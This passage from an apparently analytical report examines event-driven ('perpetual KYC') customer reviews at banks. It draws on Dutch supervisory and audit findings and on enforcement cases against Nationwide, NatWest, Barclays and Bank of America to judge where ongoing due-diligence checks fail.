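Event-driven review could further reduce repeated requests or increase them. The invented bank used to send up to 100,000 full questionnaires a year. If software closes 90 percent of triggers, staff will contact at most 30,000 customers about the rest, often with only one or two questions. If software closes half, staff may send up to 150,000 requests, and a customer who changes address, signatory and supplier in the same year could hear from the bank three times.

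A blocked account can cost a customer much more than answering questions. Suppose the bank restricts Calder's payments for two weeks because the sisters have not sent documents about the new owner. Calder takes in roughly $180,000 a month in spring, so if it cannot pay its supplier and runs out of fittings then, it could lose up to $90,000 in sales. Neither FinCEN's quantified costs nor GAO's figures include such losses, so a bank that blocks accounts more readily can appear to have become more efficient.

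Ten of the eleven banks GAO studied limited their compliance costs by avoiding certain products, places or types of customer. At least six refused to serve money services businesses, and one small bank decided against a branch near a college campus partly because of the cost of monitoring international students. FinCEN expects its 2026 proposal to make banks more willing to serve people they now turn away, but it does not estimate by how much.

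Cheaper reviews could help these customers, but triggers may also make some of them less profitable for a bank. Under a yearly schedule, the invented bank spends $500 a year reviewing a high-risk customer. If the same customer's irregular payments set off five triggers a year that a person must review, the bank spends $2,000. A small business that pays the bank less than $2,000 a year in fees could lose its account because of this expense, even if every review finds nothing wrong.

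## What happened when Dutch banks changed over together?

The Netherlands is the clearest case of a country's banks agreeing to rely on event-driven reviews. The Dutch banks' trade association published the agreement in 2023, after prosecutors and the central bank had pressed banks for five years to repair their customer files. The agreement allows but does not require banks to drop scheduled reviews, and no one appears to have published how many have done so.

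### From the ING settlement to years of file repair

In 2018 the Dutch bank ING agreed to pay €775 million to settle a criminal case. It had allowed money laundering for several years, according to DutchNews.nl's *More Dutch banks are not taking money laundering seriously* (2018). The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), told the finance minister that other banks were also too lax. ABN AMRO, another large bank, settled with prosecutors in 2021.

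De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB) supervises how banks apply the Dutch anti-money-laundering act. It put banks with serious shortcomings into remediation programmes, in which the bank and DNB agree on what the bank will repair and by when. By 2022, 28 banks had such programmes, according to DNB's report that year, *From recovery to balance*. The four largest banks spent more than €1.1 billion on fighting money laundering and terrorist financing in 2021, or 8 percent of their administrative costs. They had the equivalent of more than 10,000 full-time staff on this work, out of nearly 13,000 in the whole sector. A quarter of the four banks' spending went on remediation.

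The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined DNB's supervision of eight banks in *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("large consequences, unknown results", 2026). Six of the eight had been in remediation. Most of the remediation programmes running in 2020 were still unfinished at the end of 2024, typically three to four years behind schedule.

The eight banks' compliance costs rose even as their remediation work shrank. They told DNB that their spending grew from €1.16 billion in 2021 to about €1.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 16.7 percent after inflation, with a growing share going to ordinary operations rather than remediation. By 2024, the move toward event-driven review had produced no visible saving in the total. This is weak evidence about event-driven review itself, because the banks' agreement was only a year old and the total includes transaction monitoring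 and checks on new customers. But it does not support the large savings that sellers of perpetual KYC promise.

Reports to the authorities grew much faster than costs. Dutch banks must report "unusual" transactions, a lower threshold than the "suspicious" standard used in most EU countries. They sent 22,789 reports to the national financial intelligence unit, FIU-NL, in 2017, 262,991 in 2021 and more than 530,000 in 2024. FIU-NL declares some of these transactions suspicious and passes them to investigators. By DNB's figures, it did so with 4,163 of the banks' transactions in 2017 and 47,325 in 2021, equal to about 18 percent of the number reported in each year. By this measure, the extra reports up to 2021 were no worse than the earlier ones. But a suspicious transaction is not a proven crime, and the increase came before the agreement on event-driven review, so it is better evidence of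 the effects of file repair and stricter monitoring than of event-driven review.

### What the central bank wanted to change

In *From recovery to balance*, DNB argued that banks were following rules when they should have been judging risk. Banks told DNB they sometimes struggled to explain why they needed certain information, but asked for it anyway because they feared the supervisor. They questioned politicians and even politicians' children, though the risk these people posed often did not justify it. DNB also telephoned 31 people who had complained or asked about such checks. Almost all supported the fight against money laundering, but they found the banks' approach rigid and coercive.

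DNB also thought the banks' customer risk ratings might be flawed. In 2021 the four largest banks ended relationships with 7,700 customers for reasons related to money laundering or terrorist financing, and many of these customers had been rated low or moderate risk. This might also reflect the size of the groups. If a bank drops 0.1 percent of a million low-risk customers and 2 percent of 20,000 high-risk ones, it drops 1,000 low-risk customers and 400 high-risk ones. Its ratings are still informative, because a high-risk customer is 20 times as likely to be dropped. Some of the 7,700 had refused to cooperate with the checks, which is hard to predict from a rating.

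But errors in the ratings affect when banks review customers. DNB noted that banks rarely or never reviewed low-risk customers, so a criminal with a low rating could go undetected for a long time. Banks often reviewed customers in the lowest category only after a concrete signal, such as a rise in cash deposits, so they were already using event-driven review for these customers in 2022. They gave the heaviest scheduled reviews to customers such as scrap dealers, commercial property companies and foundations.

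DNB wanted banks to rate each customer on all the relevant facts, including those that lower the risk. A customer's sector, for example, should not determine the rating by itself. Banks might also skip some questions during a review if the customer's payments showed no increased risk. They could compare new customers with similar customers instead of asking every new customer to forecast its transactions.

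Better use of data was supposed to make this possible. DNB encouraged banks to try machine learning for rating customers and monitoring payments, and to study the links between customers as well as each customer alone. Banks had recently analysed such links to expose an underground banking network with 200 suspects. But DNB warned that models trained on poor data give poor results, so banks had to finish repairing their files first. It also wanted staff to be able to explain a model's results, and a human to decide before any transaction was permanently blocked.

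Perhaps the most important change was in how DNB proposed to treat mistakes. It accepted that a careful risk assessment could still lead to a decision that looked poor in hindsight, and that this was not necessarily a management failure. The change matters because a bank that expects to be punished for every criminal it misses has little reason to drop even useless checks.

### What the banks agreed in 2023

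DNB discussed its report with the banks in a series of round tables. In July 2023 the Dutch Banking Association, the banks' trade association, published its guidance on ongoing due diligence, the *Risk-based Industry Baseline*. The guidance allows banks to move away from fixed review cycles for all their customers, provided they have an effective system of triggers. The association reports that DNB endorsed this approach. Dutch law allows it because the law requires continuous monitoring and current customer data but sets no frequency for reviews.

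Under the baseline, software monitors a customer's recorded details and behaviour. The association gives the example of a customer who has lived at the same Dutch address for over ten years, uses simple products and makes regular payments. As long as nothing changes, the bank does not review this customer. If the customer sends and receives payments in Spain for several months in a row, the software raises an alert about a possible move abroad.

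The bank then decides how deeply to look. The baseline describes three depths.

| Depth of review | What the bank does | When it is suitable | The association's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Software applies a response the bank has set in advance and closes the alert | The risk is one the bank has decided to accept | The customer with payments in Spain, if the bank accepts the related risks |
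| Risk-differentiated | An analyst examines only the risk behind the alert | The customer is fairly simple and the software covers the main risks | A food importer with a parent company in a high-risk country starts doing business in Belgium; the bank has already assessed the other risks, so the analyst focuses on Belgium |
| Comprehensive | An analyst examines the customer's whole situation | The customer is complex, new risks have appeared, the software does not cover the risks, or the law requires it | A clothing shop with several layers of owners, and bad press about its parent, expands into hospitality, where cash is common |

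An analyst who finds more than expected in a risk-differentiated review can start a comprehensive one. The bank can also leave an alert dormant until another event makes it relevant. For example, a single payment from Spain might not matter until the customer also changes their telephone number.

Much of the saving depends on closing alerts automatically, so the association's safeguards for this step are useful. Under these safeguards, a bank should treat each decision to close a type of alert automatically as a risk assessment. It should record its reasons, the files affected and evidence of how the closures affect the risks it has identified. It needs stronger evidence when it closes more alerts at once.

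A bank can still run comprehensive reviews on a schedule, and it can use different methods for different parts of its customer base. The association does not say which types of customer must stay on a schedule, but those with complicated ownership are the obvious candidates. Its clothing-shop example is headed as a periodic review even though an alert starts it, which suggests that the banks had not fully separated how deep a review goes from when it happens.

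The baseline's main weakness is that each bank decides whether its own triggers are good enough. The association lists sensible conditions, including complete customer data, proven detection and regular testing, but calls them considerations, not minimum requirements. It sets no minimum trigger sensitivity and requires no backstop review. It concedes that "risks will be missed" and rightly adds that scheduled reviews miss risks too, but a bank with no backstop may never discover what its triggers missed.

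Banks could find out how often this happens. The baseline calls for sample checks and back-testing, in which a bank tests its detection on past cases. It also suggests comprehensive reviews to check whether the software detected all relevant risks. Banks could measure trigger sensitivity by running such reviews on a random sample of customers without alerts, but no Dutch bank appears to have published an estimate.

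### How much the bunq ruling supports the agreement

The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal had already given Dutch banks some freedom over their methods in 2022, when it ruled in a dispute between DNB and the Dutch bank bunq. The law firm Allen & Overy drew two main lessons from the ruling in its note *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*: banks have some discretion over how they meet certain duties, and they may use digital tools and data analysis for due diligence. The firm warned that DNB might still take a conservative view.

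The ruling supports the baseline's principle that banks choose their own methods, but it supports dropping scheduled reviews only indirectly. A bank would also have to argue that Dutch law sets no review frequency, and that argument no longer holds once EU law sets one.

Banks can choose how they check customers, but they must still act on what their systems find. In May 2025 De Nederlandsche Bank fined bunq €2.6 million for not following up enough on warning signs in four high-risk customers' files between January 2021 and May 2022 (*Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence*, 2025). Bunq appealed in November 2025.

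### Low-risk customers still face unnecessary checks

DNB asked five banks how they treated low-risk customers in four groups: charities and religious organisations, homeowners' associations, small businesses and retail customers, and politically exposed persons. It published the results in December 2025, and in English as *Proportionality in perspective* (2026). The banks wanted to match their checks to the risk and had taken steps to do so, but they hesitated to drop checks even where they saw no significant risk.

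One cause was that banks sometimes treated a single indicator of financial crime, published by a public body or another source, as an automatic trigger for extra measures. In DNB's example, an analyst sees cash going through a restaurant's account, raises the customer's rating and asks more questions, overlooking that restaurants commonly take cash. A scheduled review could lead to the same mistake, but event-driven review can repeat it whenever the indicator appears.

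The banks' own quality controls made this worse. Internal reviewers paid more attention to high-risk customers, and to customers wrongly rated low, than to customers with an unnecessarily high rating, so it was safest for analysts to rate a customer higher. Under an event-driven system, a higher rating usually brings closer monitoring and so more alerts, which could then push ratings higher still.

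DNB also found better practice. Specialised teams handled religious organisations and charities more proportionately. For homeowners' associations with the same administrator, one approach was to combine all the bank's questions into a single request. A bank might check whether the circumstances of a politically exposed person's relative had changed and, if it found no change, record this and ask nothing further. Banks that had adopted the banking association's separate baseline on politically exposed persons rated a smaller share of these customers high-risk. This comes closest to showing that an industry agreement changed practice, but the banks that adopted it may already have been more careful.

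The survey was small and exploratory, and it did not compare the burden on customers before and after banks moved to event-driven review. It does show that the changeover was incomplete. DNB described "less frequent reviews" of low-risk customers, so some banks still reviewed customers on a schedule in 2025.

### Quality of reviews and the risk of discrimination

De Nederlandsche Bank's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026) reports that banks were making further progress, with lighter checks on low-risk customers and more staff and expertise for high-risk ones. But their due diligence was not always deep enough, particularly in complicated cases that needed an experienced analyst. This is a warning for banks that plan to replace comprehensive reviews with narrower ones.

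In 2025 DNB examined nine banks individually, paying particular attention to the quality of event-driven reviews. It published no separate results for these reviews, such as how many changes they missed or how long they took, so it is unclear whether the shallow due diligence occurred in event-driven reviews, scheduled ones or both. It is also unclear which kind of review was involved in the case of ABN AMRO, which was fined €8.5 million in July 2026. WealthBriefing's *Compliance Corner* (2026) reports that DNB found structural shortcomings in the bank's ongoing monitoring of some high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024. That period began two months after the baseline appeared, but the timing alone does not show that event-driven review caused the shortcomings.

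DNB already has a method that could provide better evidence. In 2025 it ran test data through the sanctions screening systems of 59 financial institutions, including 21 banks. Systems at banks and payment institutions had clearly improved since a similar exercise in 2022, though 15 of the 59 institutions still had to fix their systems. DNB could test event-driven review in much the same way, by planting fictitious changes of ownership.

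DNB also followed up an earlier investigation into discrimination, this time at 26 banks and 13 payment service providers. Most banks had previously defined discrimination too narrowly, but their definitions had clearly improved. They had also taken steps on training and communication, and the largest banks had made the most progress. DNB was more concerned about indirect discrimination, in which a policy that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

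Triggers could easily have this effect. A rule that flags payments to certain countries will more often flag people with relatives there, even if the rule never mentions religion or origin. In its *Executive summary* (2026), the Netherlands Court of Audit reports that migrant churches and mosques had far more trouble with banks' checks than Catholic and Protestant churches. A list of high-risk countries might explain some questions about mosques' foreign payments, but banks also asked about domestic ones. The Court saw this difference as a sign of discrimination. It studied religious organisations in 2025, so the problem had outlasted the first two years of the baseline. But it did not compare banks that relied on triggers with those that relied on schedules, so it could not tell whether triggers had made the problem better or worse.

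### What the auditors concluded about supervision

The best-known conclusion of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *National supervision of banks* (March 2026) is that DNB's supervision of banks had made "only a limited demonstrable contribution" to preventing money laundering. DNB could not show that its supervision worked, but the Court did not find that it had failed. DNB mostly checked whether banks had procedures for recognising money laundering, and did not study whether the procedures prevented any. As the Court points out, a bank that rarely drops criminal customers may be good at keeping them out or may not be looking for them.

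Some of the reasons lie in how DNB supervised the banks. In 2024 it had the equivalent of 19 full-time staff for this work, while the banks had about 13,000 fighting money laundering. DNB looked at banks' files in 16 of the examinations that the Court of Audit studied, and only five of those covered more than 20 files. DNB had promised in 2022 to pay attention to unnecessary checks, but only one of its 31 examinations and assessments from 2020 to 2024 mentioned any. DNB acknowledged that its strictness might have led banks to carry out checks that did not match the risk.

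The Court also found signs that deadlines had harmed the quality of banks' work. It scored 647 reports of unusual transactions from 2023 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the averages for five larger banks ranged from 2.7 to 4.9. Some banks sent many reports in a short burst, often on a single day. At one large bank, the reports sent in a burst were considerably worse than the rest, mainly because staff had used standard texts without explaining the case. The Court saw indications that the bursts came from remediation deadlines, such as a promise to finish a task by the end of the quarter. Scheduled reviews carry a similar risk, since a bank short of time can meet the deadline by doing a review that finds nothing.

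These findings provide very little evidence on whether event-driven review works. The audit of DNB covered January 2020 to June 2024, and the baseline existed for only the last year of that period. The auditors also did no research inside the banks. Much of what they criticised was the older approach of strict remediation and uniform checks, which the baseline was supposed to replace.

The government blames slow implementation. In a written reply to members of parliament in April 2026, *Vragen van de leden Inge van Dijk en Straatman* (van Dijk, Straatman and Heinen, 2026), the finance minister agreed that the approach could have been better in the years the Court studied. The minister said banks still did too little to match their checks to the risk, and promised a progress letter in the second half of 2026. The minister could not estimate what the checks cost banks each year, although DNB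 had been collecting those figures from them.

### How EU deadlines will limit the Dutch model

In July 2027 the EU regulation, with its one- and five-year limits, will replace the Dutch act. Dutch banks can keep their triggers and their three depths of review. But even customers who set off no triggers and whose details haven't changed will need an update every five years.

The deadlines limit how much banks can save by reviewing less often. The invented bank with 35,000 reviews a year on the traditional cycle would still need 31,000 at the EU's maximum intervals, just 11 percent fewer, because only its medium-risk customers could wait longer. Some event-driven reviews might count toward the 31,000 if they refreshed the whole file. Most of the saving would have to come from making each update cheaper, for example by letting software confirm the details of simple customers.

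Such updates will add little protection if they rely only on the company register that the bank's triggers already use, because both will miss the same unreported sales.

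## How have ongoing customer checks failed in practice?

When regulators penalise a bank, they often publish what it knew about a customer, when it found out and what it did next. Industry-wide audits like the Dutch one rarely go into that much detail. Three British cases include enough detail to trace one customer's file over several years. A fourth case, against Bank of America, is larger and more recent, but it is mainly about transaction monitoring and reporting.

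An ongoing check can fail in four ways. The bank may not review the customer at all. It may have no trigger for the change that matters. A trigger may go off without anyone acting on it. Or someone may review the customer and reach the wrong conclusion.

### Nationwide: most customers had no reviews

In December 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Nationwide £44.1 million for weak controls between October 2016 and July 2021. Nationwide, a building society (a lender owned by its members), had about 18 million customers in 2021. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), it reviewed customers it already rated high-risk but had no process for reviewing most of the others, either on a schedule or after an event. In 2020 only about 2,000 customers, or one in 9,000, were rated high-risk. Consultants called the number "exceptionally low", and Nationwide later identified more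 than 18,000 others who might be high-risk.

Nationwide's written policy went further than British law, which requires firms to keep customer information current but sets no intervals. From October 2018 the policy required reviews every two years for high-risk customers, every three for standard-risk and every five for low-risk. In November 2019 Nationwide lengthened the standard-risk interval to five years and added a requirement for event-driven reviews. It had started a project to build both periodic and event-driven reviews by the end of 2017, but postponed the work to fix its customer data first.

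Nationwide updated most customers' information only if they applied for another product. In the year to March 2020, it collected fuller details from about 889,000 new and existing customers, 5 percent of the total. If a customer just kept the same account, Nationwide could go on holding old information indefinitely. The 2016 US rule left a similar gap for companies that never opened a second account.

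The gaps mattered most for customers who ran businesses through personal accounts. Nationwide's terms forbade this, and it offered no business current accounts, so it did not ask these customers about their trade or expected turnover. In October 2016 its internal auditors reported about 2,700 such accounts, after searching for accounts with at least 40 incoming payments a month, when the average was four. In 2017 managers decided to tolerate the problem until Nationwide launched a business account, but it dropped its plan to launch one in about April 2020. A computer model later flagged 133,200 customers for possible review, and Nationwide eventually selected about 16,000 accounts to close.

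One of these customers, whom the FCA calls Customer A, received £27.3 million from fraudulent claims on Britain's furlough scheme, which subsidised wages during the pandemic. Customer A opened an account in 2014, declared an income of £80,000 and gave a home address that contained the word "office". Nationwide rated the customer standard-risk. No salary reached the account that later received the furlough money. Over seven years the customer started more than 20 applications for accounts and credit cards and changed address 11 times. One of the addresses was linked to 59,666 companies.

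The furlough payments began in spring 2020, and Nationwide had several chances to stop them:

| When | What Nationwide learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | About 5,000 personal accounts had received furlough or grant payments, which staff noted as a strong sign of business use | It had no agreed policy for handling business use and did not adopt one until May 2021 |
| July 2020 | Its software linked Customer A, who had received about £100,000, to a suspected fraud network | A reviewer decided that the activity was not suspicious |
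| December 2020 | Internal auditors found that Customer A had received more furlough money than any other customer | It alerted the authorities in January 2021 but left the account unrestricted |
| March 2021 | Call-centre staff reported Customer A again | It took no further action, because an internal rule let staff skip a new report within three months of the last one |

Later in 2021, another £26 million arrived over eight days. Nationwide had a rule for payments above £1 million, but that rule did not cover BACS, the payment system that carried all the furlough money. The other monitoring rules ran once a month, on the previous month's activity. By the time they raised an alert, the tax authority had discovered the fraud and begun to freeze the accounts. It recovered all but about £800,000.

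A scheduled review could have found Customer A's false address before the fraud began. By late 2019 Customer A had gone more than five years without one, longer than Nationwide's policy allowed. But no realistic schedule would have caught £26 million arriving in eight days. A review triggered by furlough payments would have suited this case better, because they are easy to recognise in a personal account. Only 93 customers received more than £50,000 in furlough money, so Nationwide could have reviewed all of them. It would then have had to act on the results, which it failed to do after three internal reports about Customer A.

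### NatWest: 21 warnings about one gold dealer

In December 2021 a court fined NatWest £264.8 million for failing to monitor one customer, the gold dealer Fowler Oldfield. It was the first time a British court had convicted a bank under the UK's money laundering regulations. The judge set out the facts that NatWest and the Financial Conduct Authority had agreed (Cockerill, 2021, *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*).

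NatWest at first rejected the company as too risky. The relationship manager, the employee responsible for the account, applied again on the company's behalf, and NatWest accepted it in November 2011 with a high risk rating. The file contained two easily checked expectations, that the company would sell about £15 million of gold a year and that NatWest would not handle any of its cash. Over nearly five years the company deposited about £365 million, of which £264 million was cash.

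NatWest's policy called for a review of every high-risk customer at least once a year, but the bank never carried one out on Fowler Oldfield. The policy also called for an event-driven review when a company's directors changed, but NatWest did nothing when new directors joined in December 2011 and July 2012.

The company had mostly used the account to receive electronic transfers and withdraw cash, but in November 2013 it began depositing cash and sending transfers to gold suppliers. Its cash deposits rose from £149,000 that month to £2.4 million in June 2014, and peaked at £1.8 million a day.

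NatWest carried out an event-driven review shortly after the reversal, but only because the company had added two more directors. The analyst apparently did not compare the company's file with its payments, which included many international transactions even though the account was supposed to serve a purely British business.

A month later, Fowler Oldfield's rating fell from high to low without anyone deciding to lower it, as NatWest re-rated its commercial customers in bulk. The re-rating used industry categories from an earlier data clean-up, which had moved the company from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". That change may have caused the downgrade, though NatWest could not say for certain. The relationship manager raised the rating to medium in April 2014, and it did not return to high until March 2016.

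When review dates depend on risk ratings, a mistake like this also delays the review that might correct it. NatWest later introduced a monthly report to ensure that a drop from a high rating triggers an event-driven review. This trigger seems sensible for any bank, especially one that changes ratings in bulk.

Between November 2013 and June 2016, employees filed 11 internal reports about the company and the monitoring system raised 10 alerts. Some of the company's cash arrived in black bin bags so heavy that they tore. Workers at one cash centre noticed an unusual number of Scottish banknotes and a musty smell that suggested long storage. They set up a team to watch the deposits. The manager of another centre said it was the most suspicious activity he had seen. Other branches and cash centres took in between £12 million and £43 million without reporting anything.

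Two other warnings should have led to a review. On 30 June 2014 the relationship manager recorded a significant change in the business, with "significant money laundering implications". Three weeks later the National Crime Agency, which receives suspicious activity reports in Britain, asked NatWest for information about Fowler Oldfield. Neither warning led to a review. NatWest sent no suspicious activity report about the company itself until it learned of a police investigation in June 2016.

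Cockerill gave several reasons why the warnings had so little effect. The investigators could not see the customer's file or risk rating, and they worked in a new office with inexperienced staff who felt pressure to close alerts within 30 days. They relied too heavily on the relationship manager's explanations and did not consider earlier alerts when judging new ones. Closing an alert also made the software less likely to raise another. The software also treated cash paid in through the bank's cash centres as cheques, so it applied the wrong rules to millions of pounds.

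The number of failures suggests that they had common causes. If each of the 21 reports and alerts had an independent 30 percent chance of leading to a report to the authorities, the chance of all 21 failing would have been about 1 in 1,800. The version of the delay model with imperfect reviews gave each new review an independent chance of catching a change, which is too optimistic when successive reviewers accept the same explanation from the same colleague.

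When NatWest reviewed the company again in March 2016, the reviewer described its high use of cash as "common to the sector" and apparently examined no transactions.

In an annual review in November 2012, NatWest could have asked why a company that was not supposed to use cash at the bank was regularly withdrawing it. That review could not have caught the large deposits, which began a year later. The next annual review would have been due in November 2013, the same month as the event-driven review that missed the reversal. More triggers would also have added little, because the bank ignored or explained away most of the ones it had.

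NatWest earned about £400,000 in fees and charges from Fowler Oldfield but lost more than that on an unpaid loan, so greed does not explain the case well. Nor does a refusal to spend money on compliance, as the bank's parent group had authorised £700 million for anti-money-laundering systems between 2010 and 2015.

### Barclays: a police request that reviewers never saw

Between July 2015 and August 2016, Fowler Oldfield sent £46.8 million in 561 payments to Stunt & Co, a gold company with an account at Barclays. The FCA considers this money the proceeds of crime, and in July 2025 it fined Barclays £39.3 million. In March 2025 a court had acquitted Stunt & Co's owner, James Stunt, of money laundering, on the basis that he did not know or suspect that the money was criminal. Two directors of Fowler Oldfield were convicted on the same day.

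The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Barclays follows the account from its opening in January 2015. The application described a gold refining and trading business with an expected turnover of £3 million a year and no trade outside the EU. Barclays classified the company as a jewellery retailer and rated it low-risk. Within weeks Barclays learned that the company planned to buy gold in West Africa and sell it to wealthy people in the Middle East, but did not change the rating.

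| When | What Barclays learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Its wealth management team could not establish where Stunt's money came from | The team did not take Stunt on as a client, but did not pass its concerns to the staff responsible for Stunt & Co |
| October 2015 | Stunt & Co had formed a joint venture with Fowler Oldfield | It did not reconsider the risk rating |
| January 2016 | News reports had questioned Stunt's wealth | It began a review outside the normal cycle and finished it a year later, with the rating still low |
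| August 2016 | Law enforcement suspected Fowler Oldfield of money laundering and named Stunt & Co as a main recipient of its money | It answered the request but did not tell the staff who were reviewing the company |
| September 2016 | Police had raided both companies and arrested 12 people at Fowler Oldfield | It investigated the account and decided in March 2017 that no further action was needed |
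| 2017 to 2020 | Nine more court orders arrived, including one that froze the accounts | None of them led it to change the rating |
| March 2021 | The FCA announced criminal charges against NatWest | It began a full review of its exposure to Fowler Oldfield |

In the review that began in January 2016, Barclays asked what checks Stunt & Co had carried out on Fowler Oldfield. It received an incorporation certificate, two directors' driving licences, a set of unaudited accounts and a tax form that described the gold dealer as a retailer of food, drink or tobacco. Nobody followed up on the tax form. The employee responsible for the account estimated that Fowler Oldfield's payments implied a turnover of £150 million to £200 million a year, at least 50 times the original forecast, but Barclays still rated the company low-risk.

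The law enforcement request of August 2016 went to a small intelligence team. An analyst quickly found 20 Barclays customers who had dealt with Fowler Oldfield. But the team did not finish its work, which a member later blamed on a lack of resources, and it did not record the request where other staff could see it. The following month a separate team started investigating Stunt & Co and worked for about six months without learning of the request. The request allowed Barclays to share the information internally if it removed the agency's name, so secrecy rules did not prevent the first team from telling the second.

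That second team concluded that the payments were consistent with what Barclays knew about the company. By then they probably were, because the company had told Barclays about the joint venture and its much higher turnover, but Barclays had not verified this explanation. If a bank updates a customer's file without verifying what the customer says, suspicious payments can look normal.

Sharing the request would have done little to stop the payments. It came on 17 August 2016, and Fowler Oldfield's payments ended that month, so nearly all the £46.8 million had already arrived. A prompt reassessment might still have led Barclays to report its suspicions earlier and to look at the other 20 customers, which it did not do until 2021. Barclays had a better opportunity to stop the payments in autumn 2015. Fowler Oldfield had by then sent £8.9 million in 11 weeks, almost three times the annual turnover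 Stunt & Co had forecast, and the monitoring system had not raised an alert. A trigger that compared payments with the forecast could have caught this.

Annual reviews would probably have made little difference. The first would have been due in January 2016, when news reports prompted a review anyway. The company also avoided reviews in 2018 and 2019 because of its low rating, but the payments had ended long before then.

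Barclays said the FCA did not find that the bank had breached the money laundering regulations (Burroughes, 2025, *UK Regulator Fines Barclays For Poor Handling Of Financial Crime Risks*). This is compatible with the fine, which was for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence.

### Bank of America: learning from other people's inquiries

In October 2026 Bank of America admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act and agreed to a $1.2 billion FinCEN penalty, which the U.S. Treasury calls the third-largest in its history. According to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*, this includes $750 million credited for a penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large US banks. A separate sanctions settlement of $11.6 million brings the total to just over $1.21 billion.

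Bank of America failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the government's announcement. More than $1 billion of that involved priority risks such as Chinese money laundering networks and fraud. The bank's monitoring system also failed to properly cover trillions of dollars in transactions.

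Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that, to spot suspicious activity, the Treasury found the bank relied heavily on inquiries from law enforcement and concerns raised by other financial firms. Using this information is good practice, but it arrives only after someone outside the bank has noticed a problem. A bank that depends on it will miss criminals whom nobody else is investigating and will usually detect the others late.

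Akiva reports that the bank also left suspicious transactions uninvestigated for long periods and was slow to respond to concerns about customers who received payments from unknown third parties. Some of those payments may have been connected to drug trafficking. The bank says it has invested billions of dollars in compliance and is "far along" in fixing the problems.

This case provides little evidence about how often banks should review customers. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) restates the duty to update customer information on a risk basis, but the violations the bank admitted concern its overall programme, its checks on accounts for foreign banks and its failure to report suspicious activity. More frequent file reviews might have revealed some suspicious customers, but they would be a slow substitute for working transaction monitoring. Extra triggers would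 have sent more cases to staff who were already leaving some uninvestigated.

The $5 billion may not be the full amount, because the bank must now hire an outside firm to search past transactions for suspicious activity it missed. An independent reviewer will also examine its customer due diligence, so better evidence about its file reviews may emerge.

### Where the checks broke down

Most of the cases involve more than one kind of failure.

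| Point of breakdown | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No review took place | Nationwide did not review most customers; NatWest skipped every annual review of Fowler Oldfield | A calendar that the bank enforced |
| No working trigger existed | Nationwide's rule for large payments did not cover furlough money; NatWest's software read cash as cheques; Barclays' software raised no alert over Fowler Oldfield's payments | Better triggers, tested on realistic examples |
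| A trigger went off but nobody acted | NatWest did not review Fowler Oldfield after the note and request of mid-2014; Nationwide reported Customer A but left the account open; Barclays did not reassess Stunt & Co after the later court orders; Bank of America left suspicious transactions uninvestigated | A named person who must decide by a deadline and can restrict the account |
| The review reached the wrong conclusion | NatWest's reviewers did not compare the file with the payments; Barclays accepted explanations it had not verified; Nationwide dismissed the first report about Customer A | Access to the whole record, and evidence that does not come from the customer |

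Scheduled reviews and event triggers both determine when a bank looks at a customer. They can help if a review never took place or a trigger was missing, but they do little if the bank ignores warnings or reviews customers poorly. In all three British cases, the bank had important information before most of the money arrived.

| Customer | What the bank knew by then | Received before | Received afterwards |
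|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler Oldfield | 30 June 2014: the relationship manager had noted money laundering implications | £9.8 million in cash since November 2013 | About £191 million in cash by June 2016 |
| Stunt & Co | 8 October 2015: the company had a joint venture with Fowler Oldfield | £8.9 million | £37.9 million |
| Customer A | January 2021: Nationwide had reported its suspicions to the authorities | No more than £1.35 million | At least £26 million |

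At least four fifths of the money in each case arrived after the date in the table. These amounts are an upper limit on what faster action could have prevented, because a bank needs time to investigate and the customers might have moved their business elsewhere. Barclays also had much weaker evidence in October 2015, when it knew only of a new partner and unexpectedly large payments, than Nationwide had in January 2021. Even so, a proper response to what the banks already knew would probably have achieved more in these cases than an earlier review date.

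The cases also show why a bank should not test its triggers only by counting how many go off, since Fowler Oldfield set off many and the checks still failed. A useful test would follow each planted or real event through to the decision and check whether the person deciding had seen the earlier warnings and the actual payments.

### Why penalised cases cannot give failure rates

Penalised banks are a small and unusual sample. The FCA fined banks 13 times for weak anti-money-laundering controls between 2021 and December 2025, for a total of £300.8 million, according to its own figures. Those figures don't show how many customer reviews succeeded, or how many failed without the FCA finding out.

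A count of cases can easily mislead without the number of banks using each approach. Suppose 90 banks rely on scheduled reviews and 10 rely on triggers, and regulators penalise nine banks in the first group and one in the second. Nine tenths of the penalties would involve scheduled reviews, but the penalty rate would be 10 percent in both groups. If failures in one group were harder to discover, even the penalty rates would be a poor guide to how often reviews fail.

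The way these failures were discovered seriously limits the evidence. NatWest and Barclays learned of their exposure to Fowler Oldfield from the same criminal investigation, so the two cases are not independent. The tax authority uncovered Customer A's largest claims. The evidence leaves out failures that no outsider noticed or that a bank corrected quietly. It also leaves out customers whom a bank stopped early, which may be the best evidence that its checks work.

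Investigators, like routine examiners, can more easily prove that a bank skipped a review than that it lacked a trigger it should have had. Missed deadlines are therefore probably overrepresented in enforcement cases compared with badly designed triggers.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. A judge who knows that police suspect a gold dealer of laundering money will read 21 reports and alerts differently from an analyst who sees one of them among hundreds. At Nationwide, customers who used personal accounts for business produced 10 percent of internal reports and monitoring alerts, but relatively few of these led to a report to the authorities. The published cases do not include the number of honest customers who looked just as suspicious as the guilty ones, so it is hard to judge how many innocent people a bank would have inconvenienced by acting sooner.

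Of the three British firms, NatWest and Barclays had policies for both scheduled and triggered reviews but applied them badly, while Nationwide had neither for most of its customers. Their failures are a warning about how reviews are carried out. They don't show whether perpetual KYC works, because none of the firms had replaced scheduled reviews with a working system of triggers.

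## How does renting GPUs differ from holding a bank account?

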